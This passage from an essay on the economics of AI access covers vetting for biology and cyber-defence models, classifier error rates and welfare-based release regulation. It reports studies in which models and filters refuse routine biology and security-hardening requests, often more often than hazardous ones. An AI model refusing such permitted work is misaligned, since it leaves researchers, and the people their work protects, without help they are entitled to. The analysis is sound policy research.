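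The terms add some liability to the vetting. A company that breaks them must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties as a result, without the usual limits on its liability. This gives a large company a strong reason to watch its staff, but it matters less to a company with no assets to lose, for the reasons Shavell gave.

### Vetting for biology and biodefence

OpenAI's biology programme mostly vets institutions. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks applicants for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model, to show that their research has a clear public benefit, that they have ways to report misconduct and prevent insider misuse, and that only staff who need the model will be able to use it. The person who applies also goes through a government ID check.

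OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also describes two levels of access. The Discovery level covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. The Research level covers more advanced biology and includes the newest version of the model. Discovery users get an older version with closer monitoring, and have to pass another review to move up.

OpenAI has a separate route for biologists who want fewer restrictions on its general models. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to name someone who watches for insider threats and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its discretion here too.

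OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a new programme in May 2026. The programme sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for people building defences against epidemics, including work on early detection of outbreaks. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI also extended access to selected government bodies and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on faster vaccines.

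OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants for something close to a grant proposal, covering who will do the work, when and where, how they will share the results, and what budget they need. The form also has sections on biosecurity and on who will be able to use the model. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive but does not give detailed feedback to applicants it rejects.

All these checks are better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that Anthropic had reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that might be concerning. The people in its five published cases were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be sure whether they meant harm. Some of them might well have passed a check on their employer and qualifications. OpenAI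 does not expect its cyber vetting to prevent all misuse, and it keeps other safeguards on the people it approves.

### How often filters are wrong

The filters on AI models are usually smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that read the conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested one such system on 5,000 ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares a system of that earlier design with three newer ones. The best of these starts with a check that takes very little computation and backs it up with a more thorough one. It gave the strongest protection of the four systems and used the least computation.

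An f of 0.38% is low partly because most people never ask about anything near the filter's subject. If one conversation in a hundred were about biology, and all the extra refusals fell on those, the filter would refuse 38% of them. To learn how often filters refuse biologists, researchers have to test the filters on biology.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software around it on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which is similar to developing antivenom.

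On these figures d is smaller than f, which would make the filters worse than a lottery, but the figures understate how well the filters perform in ordinary use. Wintermute and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, including routine tasks that often contain alarming words and hazardous tasks that look innocent. They also point out that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Still, the results show that the filters are poor at the cases where a biologist would most want them to be good.

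Most of the refusals came from the filters, not the models. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues therefore hoped that letting models reason about the biology would help. When they asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge the tasks instead of doing them, the models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous ones, up from 13%. But in one setup GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the routine tasks. The sample is small because the filters had already blocked so many tasks, but so far the model seems to have become more likely to refuse tasks in general.

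Filters and models do much better on requests that are openly dangerous. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 15 requests that any careful system should refuse, repeating each request five times. Seven models refused every time, including four versions of Claude. At the other extreme, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused once in 75 attempts.

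Weidener and colleagues also wrote 141 protein-design requests in sets of three, which differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. They argue that these rates are a bad guide to safety, because a model can score highly by refusing everything. They prefer Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the riskiest requests minus the rate on the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the best J, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at catching risky requests.

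Youden's J is close to d − f, so it measures whether a filter can tell the groups apart. (The two differ slightly because even the riskiest requests in those sets could come from honest researchers.) But J treats a missed danger and a wrongful refusal as equally bad. In the running example, one more percentage point of f costs $10 million, while one more point of d is worth $20 million if h is $20 million, but only $2 million if h is $2 million. The two errors matter equally only when h is about $10 million, so a developer who picked the filter with the best J could easily pick the wrong one.

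### When almost every refusal is a mistake

The screening rule in the running example turns away 20,078 people, of whom only 80, or one in 251, are dangerous. Because there are 9,999 safe users for every dangerous one, turning away 2% of safe users excludes far more people than turning away 80% of dangerous users.

The share of refusals that are correct is:

d × D ÷ (d × D + f × S)

For half the refusals to be correct, the rule would have to lower f from 2% to 0.008%. No filter in the tests above comes close to that on difficult requests, and vetting is unlikely to either. As long as offenders are this rare, a screen that catches most of them will mainly refuse innocent people.

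The rule is still worth having because admitting a dangerous user does far more harm than refusing a safe one. On average, each refusal costs safe users about $1,000 and prevents about $80,000 of net harm. How often the rule is right is therefore a poor measure of its value. Admitting everyone would be right about 99.99% of people, compared with about 98% for this rule, but would leave society far worse off.

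The screen is not worthwhile if offenders are too rare, though. With ten dangerous users in a million instead of 100, the rule stops eight of them and prevents $160 million of net harm, at a cost of $20 million to safe users. With only one, it prevents $16 million on average and still costs $20 million. The screen therefore needs at least two dangerous users in a million to be worthwhile, even though each would do $20 million of damage.

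Whether the 20,078 people should get an appeal depends on how much harm the dangerous ones among them would cause. Suppose an appeal clears 95% of the safe people and wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous ones. It gives about 19,000 safe people their access back, which is worth $19 million, and lets about eight dangerous people through. If each of those eight causes $2 million of harm, the total harm is $15.9 million, so the appeal is worth holding if it costs less than about $150 a person. If each causes $20 million, the appeal does far more harm than good, because the harm from even one dangerous person exceeds the gain from all 19,000 safe ones. An appeal then has to bring in much better evidence than the original check, and having someone else review the same file isn't enough.

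### Moving the threshold

A filter usually gives each request a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the filter blocks it. If p is the chance that a request is dangerous, the best rule is to block it when:

p > v ÷ (v + h − g)

This is the cut-off of about 1 in 20,000 from the biopsy comparison, written out in full. It falls as the harm rises, so a more dangerous technology justifies blocking more innocent-looking requests. It rises with the value of safe use, to about 1 in 200 for someone whose work is worth $100,000 instead of $1,000.

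The next table shows the effect on the whole population for an invented filter with three settings. It uses the running example's numbers, except that safe users gain $10,000 each in the last column. Welfare is in millions of dollars:

| Setting | h = $200,000 | h = $2 million | h = $20 million | h = $20 million, v = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 980.9 | 800.9 | −999.1 | 8,000.0 |
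| Lenient (d = 50%, f = 0.1%) | 989.4 | 899.4 | −0.6 | 8,989.5 |
| Middle (d = 80%, f = 2%) | 976.1 | 940.1 | 580.1 | 9,399.2 |
| Strict (d = 95%, f = 15%) | 849.0 | 840.0 | 750.0 | 8,399.2 |

Each tenfold rise in harm makes a stricter setting best, while a tenfold rise in the value of safe use moves the best setting back from strict to middle. *BioTIER* (2026) describes developers as mostly choosing between refusing broad areas of biology and allowing nearly everything. Either choice could be right for some values of h and v, but a single setting for all of biology will be wrong for much of it, because h differs greatly between questions about plant breeding and questions about smallpox.

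Anthropic has moved its thresholds in roughly this way. *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for its Fable 5 model than for any earlier launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted many false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This is the right kind of argument for a wide margin, but working out how wide it should be would require figures for h and v.

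A developer can also improve the filter itself, which is better than moving the threshold because it can raise d without raising f. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. But Anthropic had also updated the safeguards, so it still expected Fable 5.1 to block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5 did at launch.

The cut-off depends on what a blocked user loses, which can be much less than v. According to Anthropic, most blocked requests on the Fable models go to a less capable model that can answer them. If the weaker model provides 80% of the value, a blocked safe user loses $200 instead of $1,000, and the cut-off falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000. Blocking more readily therefore makes sense when there is a good fallback, provided that the weaker model is not much help to an attacker.

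### What safe users gain from AI

The $1,000 in the running example is invented, but it is close to a real estimate. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson found that Americans would want an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month. With about 82 million adult users, this comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, or almost $1,200 a year for each user.

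If a screening rule wrongly cut off 2% of those people from all generative AI, they would lose about $1.9 billion a year. Restricting one model would nearly always cause a smaller loss, because the people it excludes can use something else. If the next-best model gave them 90% of the value, they would lose about $190 million a year. The estimate is for 2024, when AI was much less useful than it is today, so the present figure is probably higher.

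The loss can even be close to zero when safe users have a good alternative. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question from a molecular biologist, Joshua Quick, about a chemical that removes human cells from patients' samples so that laboratories can study the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. An open-weight model from DeepSeek answered in under four minutes for five cents, and Quick scored its answer 85%, ten points more than that of the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one judge, but it illustrates why v in the test should be the value of access beyond what the alternatives provide.

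A survey of users also leaves out how their work benefits everyone else. If a vaccine arrives a month earlier, most of the people it saves will never have used the model that helped design it. A security researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who runs it, but usually collects only a small part of the value. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that safety researchers need deep access to models, so tight restrictions now could delay work that would make later models safer. The $97 billion includes none of these benefits, which for a few professions may be much larger than the private gains.

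### Why researchers lose the most

Filters also block people in those professions most often. Network defenders have to ask how attackers get in, and antivenom developers have to ask about venom. Their questions are largely the same as an attacker's, so the two are hard to tell apart.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing security gaps before someone uses them) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused none of the requests about reading logs, which looks nothing like an attack.

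The models refused 21.8% of the time when the students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. This makes some sense, because anyone can type that they are authorised, and attackers often do. Such a claim is poor evidence until somebody checks it, which is the purpose of vetting.

Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so their figures do not describe today's systems. They also counted vague answers as refusals. But the later results in biology suggest the basic problem remains.

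A refusal can also do more harm when an AI agent is doing the work. If an agent needs ten steps to clean up after a break-in, and a filter has a 5% chance of blocking each step, the agent has only about a 60% chance of finishing. A person might rephrase the question or do the blocked step by hand, but an unattended agent may stop, possibly while the intruder still has access.

These losses can change the result of the welfare test. Suppose 1,000 of the million people in the running example are researchers, and each one's work is worth an extra $500,000 a year to third parties. If the screening rule refused researchers at the same 2% rate as everyone else, it would exclude 20 of them and third parties would lose $10 million. If it refused 40% of them, about the rate at which GPT-5.5's filter blocked routine biology, third parties would lose $200 million. The overall f could still be 2%, so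 the average would not reveal the difference. With h at $20 million, the rule would still be worth having, since it would prevent about $1.6 billion of net harm. With h at $2 million, it would prevent $159 million and cost $220 million, so open access would be better.

Vetting can recover most of this loss. Suppose that the 1,000 researchers and the 100 dangerous users all send the same kinds of request. If a filter uses only the request, each sender has a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous. For researchers this valuable, when h is $20 million, access should be refused if that chance is above about 1 in 41, so the filter should refuse everyone. If users must also pass a check on identity and employer, which 90% of researchers and only 1% of dangerous users pass, about 1 in 900 of those who pass is dangerous, and they should get access.

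If the screening rule had refused 400 researchers and 80 attackers, this check would readmit 360 of the researchers, whose work is worth $180 million to third parties. It would also readmit less than one attacker on average, at a cost of $16 million. So the best arrangement here is a fairly strict filter for the public and a vetted route around it for people whose honest work looks dangerous. OpenAI's programmes combine the two in this way. Wintermute and colleagues similarly think an assistant open to everyone should follow a different standard from a platform for verified scientists.

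The result depends on only 1% of attackers passing the check. If 20% passed, the check would readmit 16 of the 80, and the $320 million of harm would outweigh the benefit. A vetted route also attracts attackers, because an approved account is worth more than an ordinary one. They may steal an approved account or get a job at an approved company. These risks are a good reason for OpenAI to require security keys and insider-threat checks, even though honest applicants find them tiresome.

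### Privacy

Vetting and filtering both require information that people might prefer to keep private. A vetted researcher hands over a government ID and a description of work that may still be secret. A filter scans every conversation, including those about illness or debt. People who mind this may stop using the model or avoid asking it certain questions, and so lose some of its value even though nobody has refused them anything.

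The test should also count the cost of identity checks to users, which can exceed the cost of wrongly excluding safe users. If each of the million users in the running example would pay $50 to avoid an identity check, checking everyone costs $50 million, compared with the $20 million that excluded safe users lose. Checking only the 1,000 researchers who want the riskiest capabilities costs $50,000. It is therefore usually better to ask for identification only when someone wants a capability that requires it, as Daybreak does.

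How long a developer keeps the data also matters. Records of past requests help to catch someone who spreads an attack over many conversations. But they may also contain an unpublished discovery or the weak points of a client's network, which would give a thief a list of targets. OpenAI offers some customers "zero data retention", under which it does not keep their requests, but a company approved for Daybreak has to apply for this separately. A hospital that nobody suspects of misuse may have to do without the model because it cannot let its data sit on someone else's computers.

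### Small firms and independent researchers

Much of the cost of passing a check does not depend on the applicant's size. If the paperwork, security systems and staff time come to $50,000, a company with 5,000 employees pays $10 per employee, while a five-person laboratory pays $10,000 per person. Many small groups will not apply, so an agency that counted only the applicants it turned away would underestimate f.

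Some of the rules exclude small applicants outright. Independent security researchers cannot apply for Daybreak Red, however good their record. The academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at American universities, and it does not give a laboratory's own software access, as the institutional route does. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, which OpenAI attributes to its identity-verification and eligibility requirements.

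Others are refused without explanation. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying to Daybreak's predecessor for personal research. Anthropic's similar programme had accepted the researcher immediately. Persona confirmed the researcher's identity, but OpenAI's system still reported that it could not verify the identity or that the account was ineligible, and support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. The researcher suspected a bug. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why unexplained refusals are harmful, since neither the applicant nor the developer can correct a mistake.

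There is a reasonable argument for preferring institutions. An employer can notice when someone behaves oddly, and risks losing money and reputation if it doesn't. An approved organisation is also easier to hold to its promises than an individual who has only proved their identity. If d really is much higher for institutions, the developer should set a stricter standard for individuals. But that doesn't justify refusing all of them, since some can offer other evidence, such as years of published work or colleagues who can vouch for them.

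Refusing someone access also affects other people. Kembery and colleagues warn that restrictive access can concentrate both the benefits of AI and the power to make decisions about it. A large company with Red access can test its own network, while a small clinic that relies on an independent consultant without Red access has to use weaker tools. Attackers would then have a reason to target the clinic instead. Under the test, a refusal that looks like a loss of $1,000 to one consultant also raises the expected harm to the clinic's patients.

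OpenAI has reduced some of these barriers. In April, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the company was offering the model only to qualified customers in the United States. By June, OpenAI had opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, including those without an OpenAI enterprise account (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). The biodefence programme also offers free use and invites small and medium-sized companies to apply.

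A developer or government could also pay for the checks, since the public gets much of the benefit. If vetting an independent researcher costs $5,000 and a valuable researcher's work is worth $500,000 to other people, the checks are worth paying for even if only one applicant in fifty is that valuable, as long as they keep out nearly all the dangerous applicants. But a researcher who would personally gain only $1,000 from access won't apply if they have to pay the $5,000 themselves.

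## Deciding while the harm is still uncertain

The choice between taxes, liability and restrictions has so far relied on knowing the harm, or at least its average. But h, the harm that access adds for each dangerous user, may be unclear today and much clearer after a year of tests or experience. The decision then includes when to release the technology as well as who may use it, and a mistake is worse if it is irreversible.

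### The value of waiting

In the running example, open access gains about $800 million a year if h is $2 million and loses about $1,000 million a year if h is $20 million. Suppose the technology is an AI model, there is a 40% chance that h is $20 million, and a year of research will show which value is right. For simplicity, we count only two years, weight them equally, and assume for now that nobody can screen users.

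The developer could publish the weights now, which it cannot undo, or wait for the research. It could also run the model on its own computers and withdraw it if the news is bad. The table shows welfare over the two years in millions of dollars:

| Policy | If h is $2 million (60%) | If h is $20 million (40%) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 1,600 | −2,000 | 160 |
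| Wait a year, then publish only if h is low | 800 | 0 | 480 |
| Host the model now, withdraw it if h is high | 1,600 | −1,000 | 560 |

Waiting is worth three times as much as publishing now, although publishing now has a positive expected value and would pass a cost-benefit test that ignored timing. Waiting gives up an expected $80 million in the first year but avoids an expected loss of $400 million in the second. Economists call the difference of $320 million an option value, because waiting preserves the option not to publish. If the developer can withdraw the model after release, publishing now also preserves that option, and waiting is worth $80 million less than publishing now.

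If nobody expected to learn more about the harm, publishing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of high harm was below 44%. When waiting a year would reveal whether the harm is high, publishing immediately is best only if that chance is below 29%.

Suppose the research sometimes misses high harm but never raises a false alarm. Waiting is still better in this example if the research has more than a one in five chance of detecting high harm when it exists. If the research cannot detect high harm at all, waiting wastes a year.

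More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the possible outcomes were a gain of $1,200 million a year and a loss of $1,600 million, publishing now would still be worth $160 million, but waiting would be worth $720 million. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) proves a general version of this result for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A wider spread of outcomes around the same average raises the value of waiting and of a small pilot but leaves the value of immediate full deployment unchanged, so uncertainty can be a reason to experiment as well as to hold back.

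A restriction can greatly reduce the loss from waiting. The screening rule in the running example is worth about $940 million a year at the lower level of harm and $580 million at the higher one, or $796 million on average. A developer that hosts the model could apply the rule while the research continues, then relax it, tighten it or withdraw the model.

### Many sectors and a possible disaster

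In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then causes damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. For example, language models might be impossible to remove from secondary schools even after teachers discovered that they harmed learning.

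Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. If one is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years to arrive on average.

A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output this year exceeds the product of three things:

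- the chance that the disaster arrives this year
- the chance that the sector could not switch back
- the loss from being unable to switch back

That loss is the value today of all future damage, plus the output the old technology would have produced, minus what the new technology still produces.

Gradual adoption lets society collect some of the gains while it learns about the risk. Adopting the technology everywhere at once would bring the gains sooner, but a disaster would then leave many sectors stuck with it. As years pass without a disaster, the chance of one falls and the new technology's lead in quality grows, so adoption becomes worthwhile in sectors with larger potential damage. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up. When the chance of a disaster is already small, halving it roughly doubles the loss that society should be willing to risk.

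Acemoglu and Lensman's example assumes that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The next table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology and shows the best share of sectors using it, provided that no disaster has happened:

| Quiet years | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Share adopting, growth of 2.6% | Share adopting, growth of 3.8% |
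|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Faster growth raises adoption slightly at first, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. After that it slows adoption, even though a faster-growing technology offers more.

One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's quality. For example, a model that writes better prose also writes better disinformation. Suppose a sector's damage would be three times its output. If the sector were trapped, it would lose a net twice its output each year, and the loss would grow as the technology improved. At their discount rate of 4%, these losses are worth 143 times the sector's current yearly output if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, but 1,000 times if it grows by 3.8%.

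The other reason is that faster growth puts more of the benefits far in the future. A short delay then loses only a small part of the total, while a disaster could destroy most of it.

The result reverses when the damage is smaller than the output. Using the new technology in a sector would then eventually be worthwhile even after a disaster, so adoption should be faster when growth is faster. Gradual adoption is still best because it avoids being stuck with the new technology before the technology is good enough to make up for the damage.

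The long delays in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters. The assumption about switching back matters even more. If one sector in 20 were unable to switch back, instead of one in two, their formula would give full adoption after about 15 years at the lower growth rate, compared with a little over 40. They acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, so an effective restriction may be an alternative to delay.

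### Why one tax for every sector is not enough

In this model, firms adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set sector by sector would correct this, with higher rates in sectors that do more damage to outsiders or where switching back would be harder.

Setting a separate tax for every sector takes detailed knowledge, but a single rate generally fails because it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Suppose a social media company would cause damage worth five times its output and bear a fifth of that damage, while a haulage company would cause damage worth twice its output and bear all of it. The social media company expects to lose less, so it adopts first at any single rate, although it would be better for society if it adopted last. A single rate can produce the best result only if the sectors that do the most damage to society also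 bear the most damage themselves.

Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, while other sectors choose when to adopt it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term more often means a supervised trial. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation whenever firms in every sector bear less than the full damage. Adding a uniform tax improves the outcome further, because the tax also affects when the unrestricted sectors adopt the technology.

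The regulator still has to know roughly which sectors could do the most damage. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is realistic, and point out that the European Union's proposed AI Act already singled out high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. But barring a sector restrains only the firms in it. A ban could keep an AI model out of schools or power stations, but it wouldn't stop an attacker outside the power sector from using a general coding model against a power station. The rule is therefore better at preventing damage from ordinary business use than deliberate misuse.

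### A limited trial before full release

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger just by waiting. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that somebody has to use the technology for society to learn about the danger. A developer can release an AI model to a limited group, and a larger group gives a better chance of finding out how harmful it is. The developer can then release it to everyone or withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are sincerely more optimistic than the regulator, and that the regulator cannot observe what a developer believes.

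In their model, the best policy is for the regulator to approve full release immediately if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise, the regulator requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the technology.

The best size for a trial depends on the regulator's beliefs. In the running example, suppose the regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that h is $20 million. Suppose also that the chance of a trial settling the question is the square root of the share of users who take part, so a trial with 1% of users has a 10% chance and one with 25% has a 50% chance. Each trial user costs society $460 on average. Settling the question is worth $240 million, because there is a 30% chance that it leads to a release worth $800 million. The best trial then has about 68,000 users and a 26% chance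 of settling the question, and it is worth $31 million after subtracting the harm it does.

A developer that puts the chance of high harm at 60% would prefer a trial with 327,000 users, even if the developer had to pay for all the harm. By the regulator's figures, that trial would lose $13 million.

Liability therefore fails here even if the developer can pay any damages and is certain to be sued, because it expects those damages to be lower than the regulator does. This differs from the reasons Shavell gave.

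A tax based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm does better but is still not enough. The developer pays the right amount for each trial user, but it is still too optimistic about the trial's results, so it overestimates how much they are worth. In the example, it would choose 121,000 users. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. With a single tax rate for all developers, some trials would be too large and others too small.

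A limit on the number of users avoids the problem because even the most pessimistic developer wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does. Every developer therefore goes up to the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could produce the same result if it took all of a developer's revenue whenever the trial was the wrong size, but such a tax would effectively be a limit.

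Limited trials also do better when developers cannot pay for all the harm. If a developer's payments cannot exceed its revenue, liability leads to too much release even when everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on expected harm leads to the right final decision but too large a trial, while limiting the trial and then requiring approval still works.

This result depends on treating the regulator's beliefs as correct. If the developer in the example is right that the chance of high harm is 60%, the regulator's small trial is worth $64 million, but the larger one would have been worth $91 million. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs throughout, so their proof cannot show that regulators judge risks better than developers do.

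Regulators may be too cautious. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, point out that many agencies have a duty to protect consumers but not firms' profits. They give the American ban on cyclamate sweeteners as an example of excessive caution, since other countries found little evidence of harm. But they credit the American ban on thalidomide with preventing severe harm. In their model, regulators should have the power to ban a product without proof of harm only when the expected harm is large.

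Figueroa and colleagues also find that rules leading the regulator to good decisions can discourage firms from looking for harm before release. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that discovers harm only exposes itself to fines. If the regulator bans such products and charges the maximum fine once the harm is known, research can lift the ban, but the fine takes all the profit. A regulator who wants firms to investigate may have to accept some worse decisions later, for example by keeping fines lower than would otherwise be best.

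The two-stage policy also works less well when developers can choose what to build. In a working paper of the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer decide how innovative its model would be. Their 2024 revision concluded that testing and approval did not guarantee an efficient result. The 2026 version takes the model as given, which is one reason its conclusion is stronger. A rule that works well for a finished model may still give developers weak incentives to build a safer one.

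### Who takes part in the trial

Trials of this kind are already common in finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach. A trial with a few hundred ordinary customers can show that a loan contract is confusing, because any of them might misunderstand it.

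Deliberate misuse is much rarer. If one user in 10,000 is dangerous, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users has a 90% chance of including none. A trial limited to vetted users is safer but even less informative about how criminals would behave. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its AI system Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of the trials their model predicts. But that release also gave selected defenders early access, so its users were not a sample of the public.

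A developer can make up for some of this by paying experts to attack the model or misuse it under supervision.

### Harms that people discover only through use

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the economic case for this view. If people learn about a harm only when they use the technology, delaying its release also delays that knowledge, so waiting has no option value.

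Gans's model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each period and may also do damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that it is harmful is m, and the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts AI. If society can reverse adoption and weights both periods equally, full adoption in the first period is best when:

m < 2b ÷ (d + b)

(The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but Gans's own expression for welfare requires a plus.)

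In the running example, b is $800 million and d is $1,800 million, so it is best to release the technology if the chance of high harm is below 62%. If society could not learn how harmful the technology is, the limit would be 44%. Between 44% and 62%, society should release the technology even though it can expect to lose money in the first year, because it may discover that the technology is safe and can withdraw it if not.

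When society cannot reverse the adoption of AI, the chance to learn about its harms through use can justify either less adoption or more. Optimists who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere should start with part of the economy, to avoid locking in damage across all of it. Pessimists who would otherwise reject AI may have reason to adopt a little in order to learn.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which research reveals the harm without public use. The next table compares the two in the running example. Each entry gives the best release in the first year and, in brackets, the expected welfare over two years in millions of dollars:

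| What reveals the harm | Can the developer undo the release? | 40% chance of high harm | 55% chance of high harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of research | Yes | Everyone (560) | Nobody (360) |
| A year of research | No | Nobody (480) | Nobody (360) |
| Public use | Yes | Everyone (560) | Everyone (170) |
| Public use | No | 60% of users (224) | Nobody, in either year (0) |

Consider two cases with the same costs, benefits and probabilities, in which the chance of high harm is 55% and the release is reversible. If society learns how harmful the technology is through research, it is best to delay release for a year, but if it learns through use, it is best to release the technology to everyone immediately. Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman therefore depends mainly on how society learns about the harm, and then on whether it can undo the release.

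Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave to future work the possibility that early adoption speeds up learning, and note that early adoption might also increase the risks. Gans thinks research works well for drugs and physical products, but less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

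### What different kinds of evidence can reveal

For AI misuse, both sides are partly right. Before the model is released to the public, laboratory trials and simulated break-ins can measure p₁, the chance that an attempt succeeds with access. They are much less useful for estimating a, the chance that someone tries, or how quickly banks and hospitals would improve their defences. People may not learn those things until the model is in use.

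Frequent harms show up quickly once a technology is in use. If a hosted model made it easy to write convincing scam emails, banks would probably notice within weeks, and the developer could change its safeguards. Gans's argument is strong in such cases.

Because the worst kinds of misuse are rare, a period of public use without a disaster is very little evidence that a model is safe from them. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model will lead to a $100 billion attack once every 31 years on average. After a year of public use without such an attack, that chance falls only to 39%, and after ten years it is still 33%. Laboratory tests usually provide better evidence, so a year's delay is useful if the tests can be finished in that time.

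Gans finds that when society learns through reversible use, spending on defences also reduces the benefit of adopting quickly in order to learn, because any harm discovered would be smaller. If hospitals keep good backups, for example, it matters less whether the developer finds out about a new kind of ransomware this month or next.

### Speed limits

A regulator who isn't sure whether learning from wider use or learning from the passage of time matters more can let use grow in steps. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that people learn about in both ways and whose scale can rise but never fall. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and raises it when the news is good.

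They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer has learned privately and however much it undervalues harm to others or overvalues success. The limit holds the developer back if it wants to go faster than society would. If the developer chooses to go slower, it may have learned something worrying, and its caution then protects everyone else too. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reaches a similar conclusion for limits that the regulator adjusts as it becomes more or less confident that a technology is safe.

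The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. This matters because a developer that expected the regulator to give in might ignore bad news and keep expanding. Slower growth also gives researchers and lawmakers time to reduce the harm, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that adding this effect to the model doesn't change the main result.

A guarantee about the worst case can sacrifice a lot of benefit if the worst case is unlikely, as with Kang's ceilings. The regulator must also be able to control the scale of use. It can do this for a hosted model by limiting the number of accounts or the tasks they may perform, but not for a model whose weights the developer has published. A developer that intends to publish can still run a hosted trial first, but the trial will understate the danger if it relies on safeguards that people can later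 remove from the published model.

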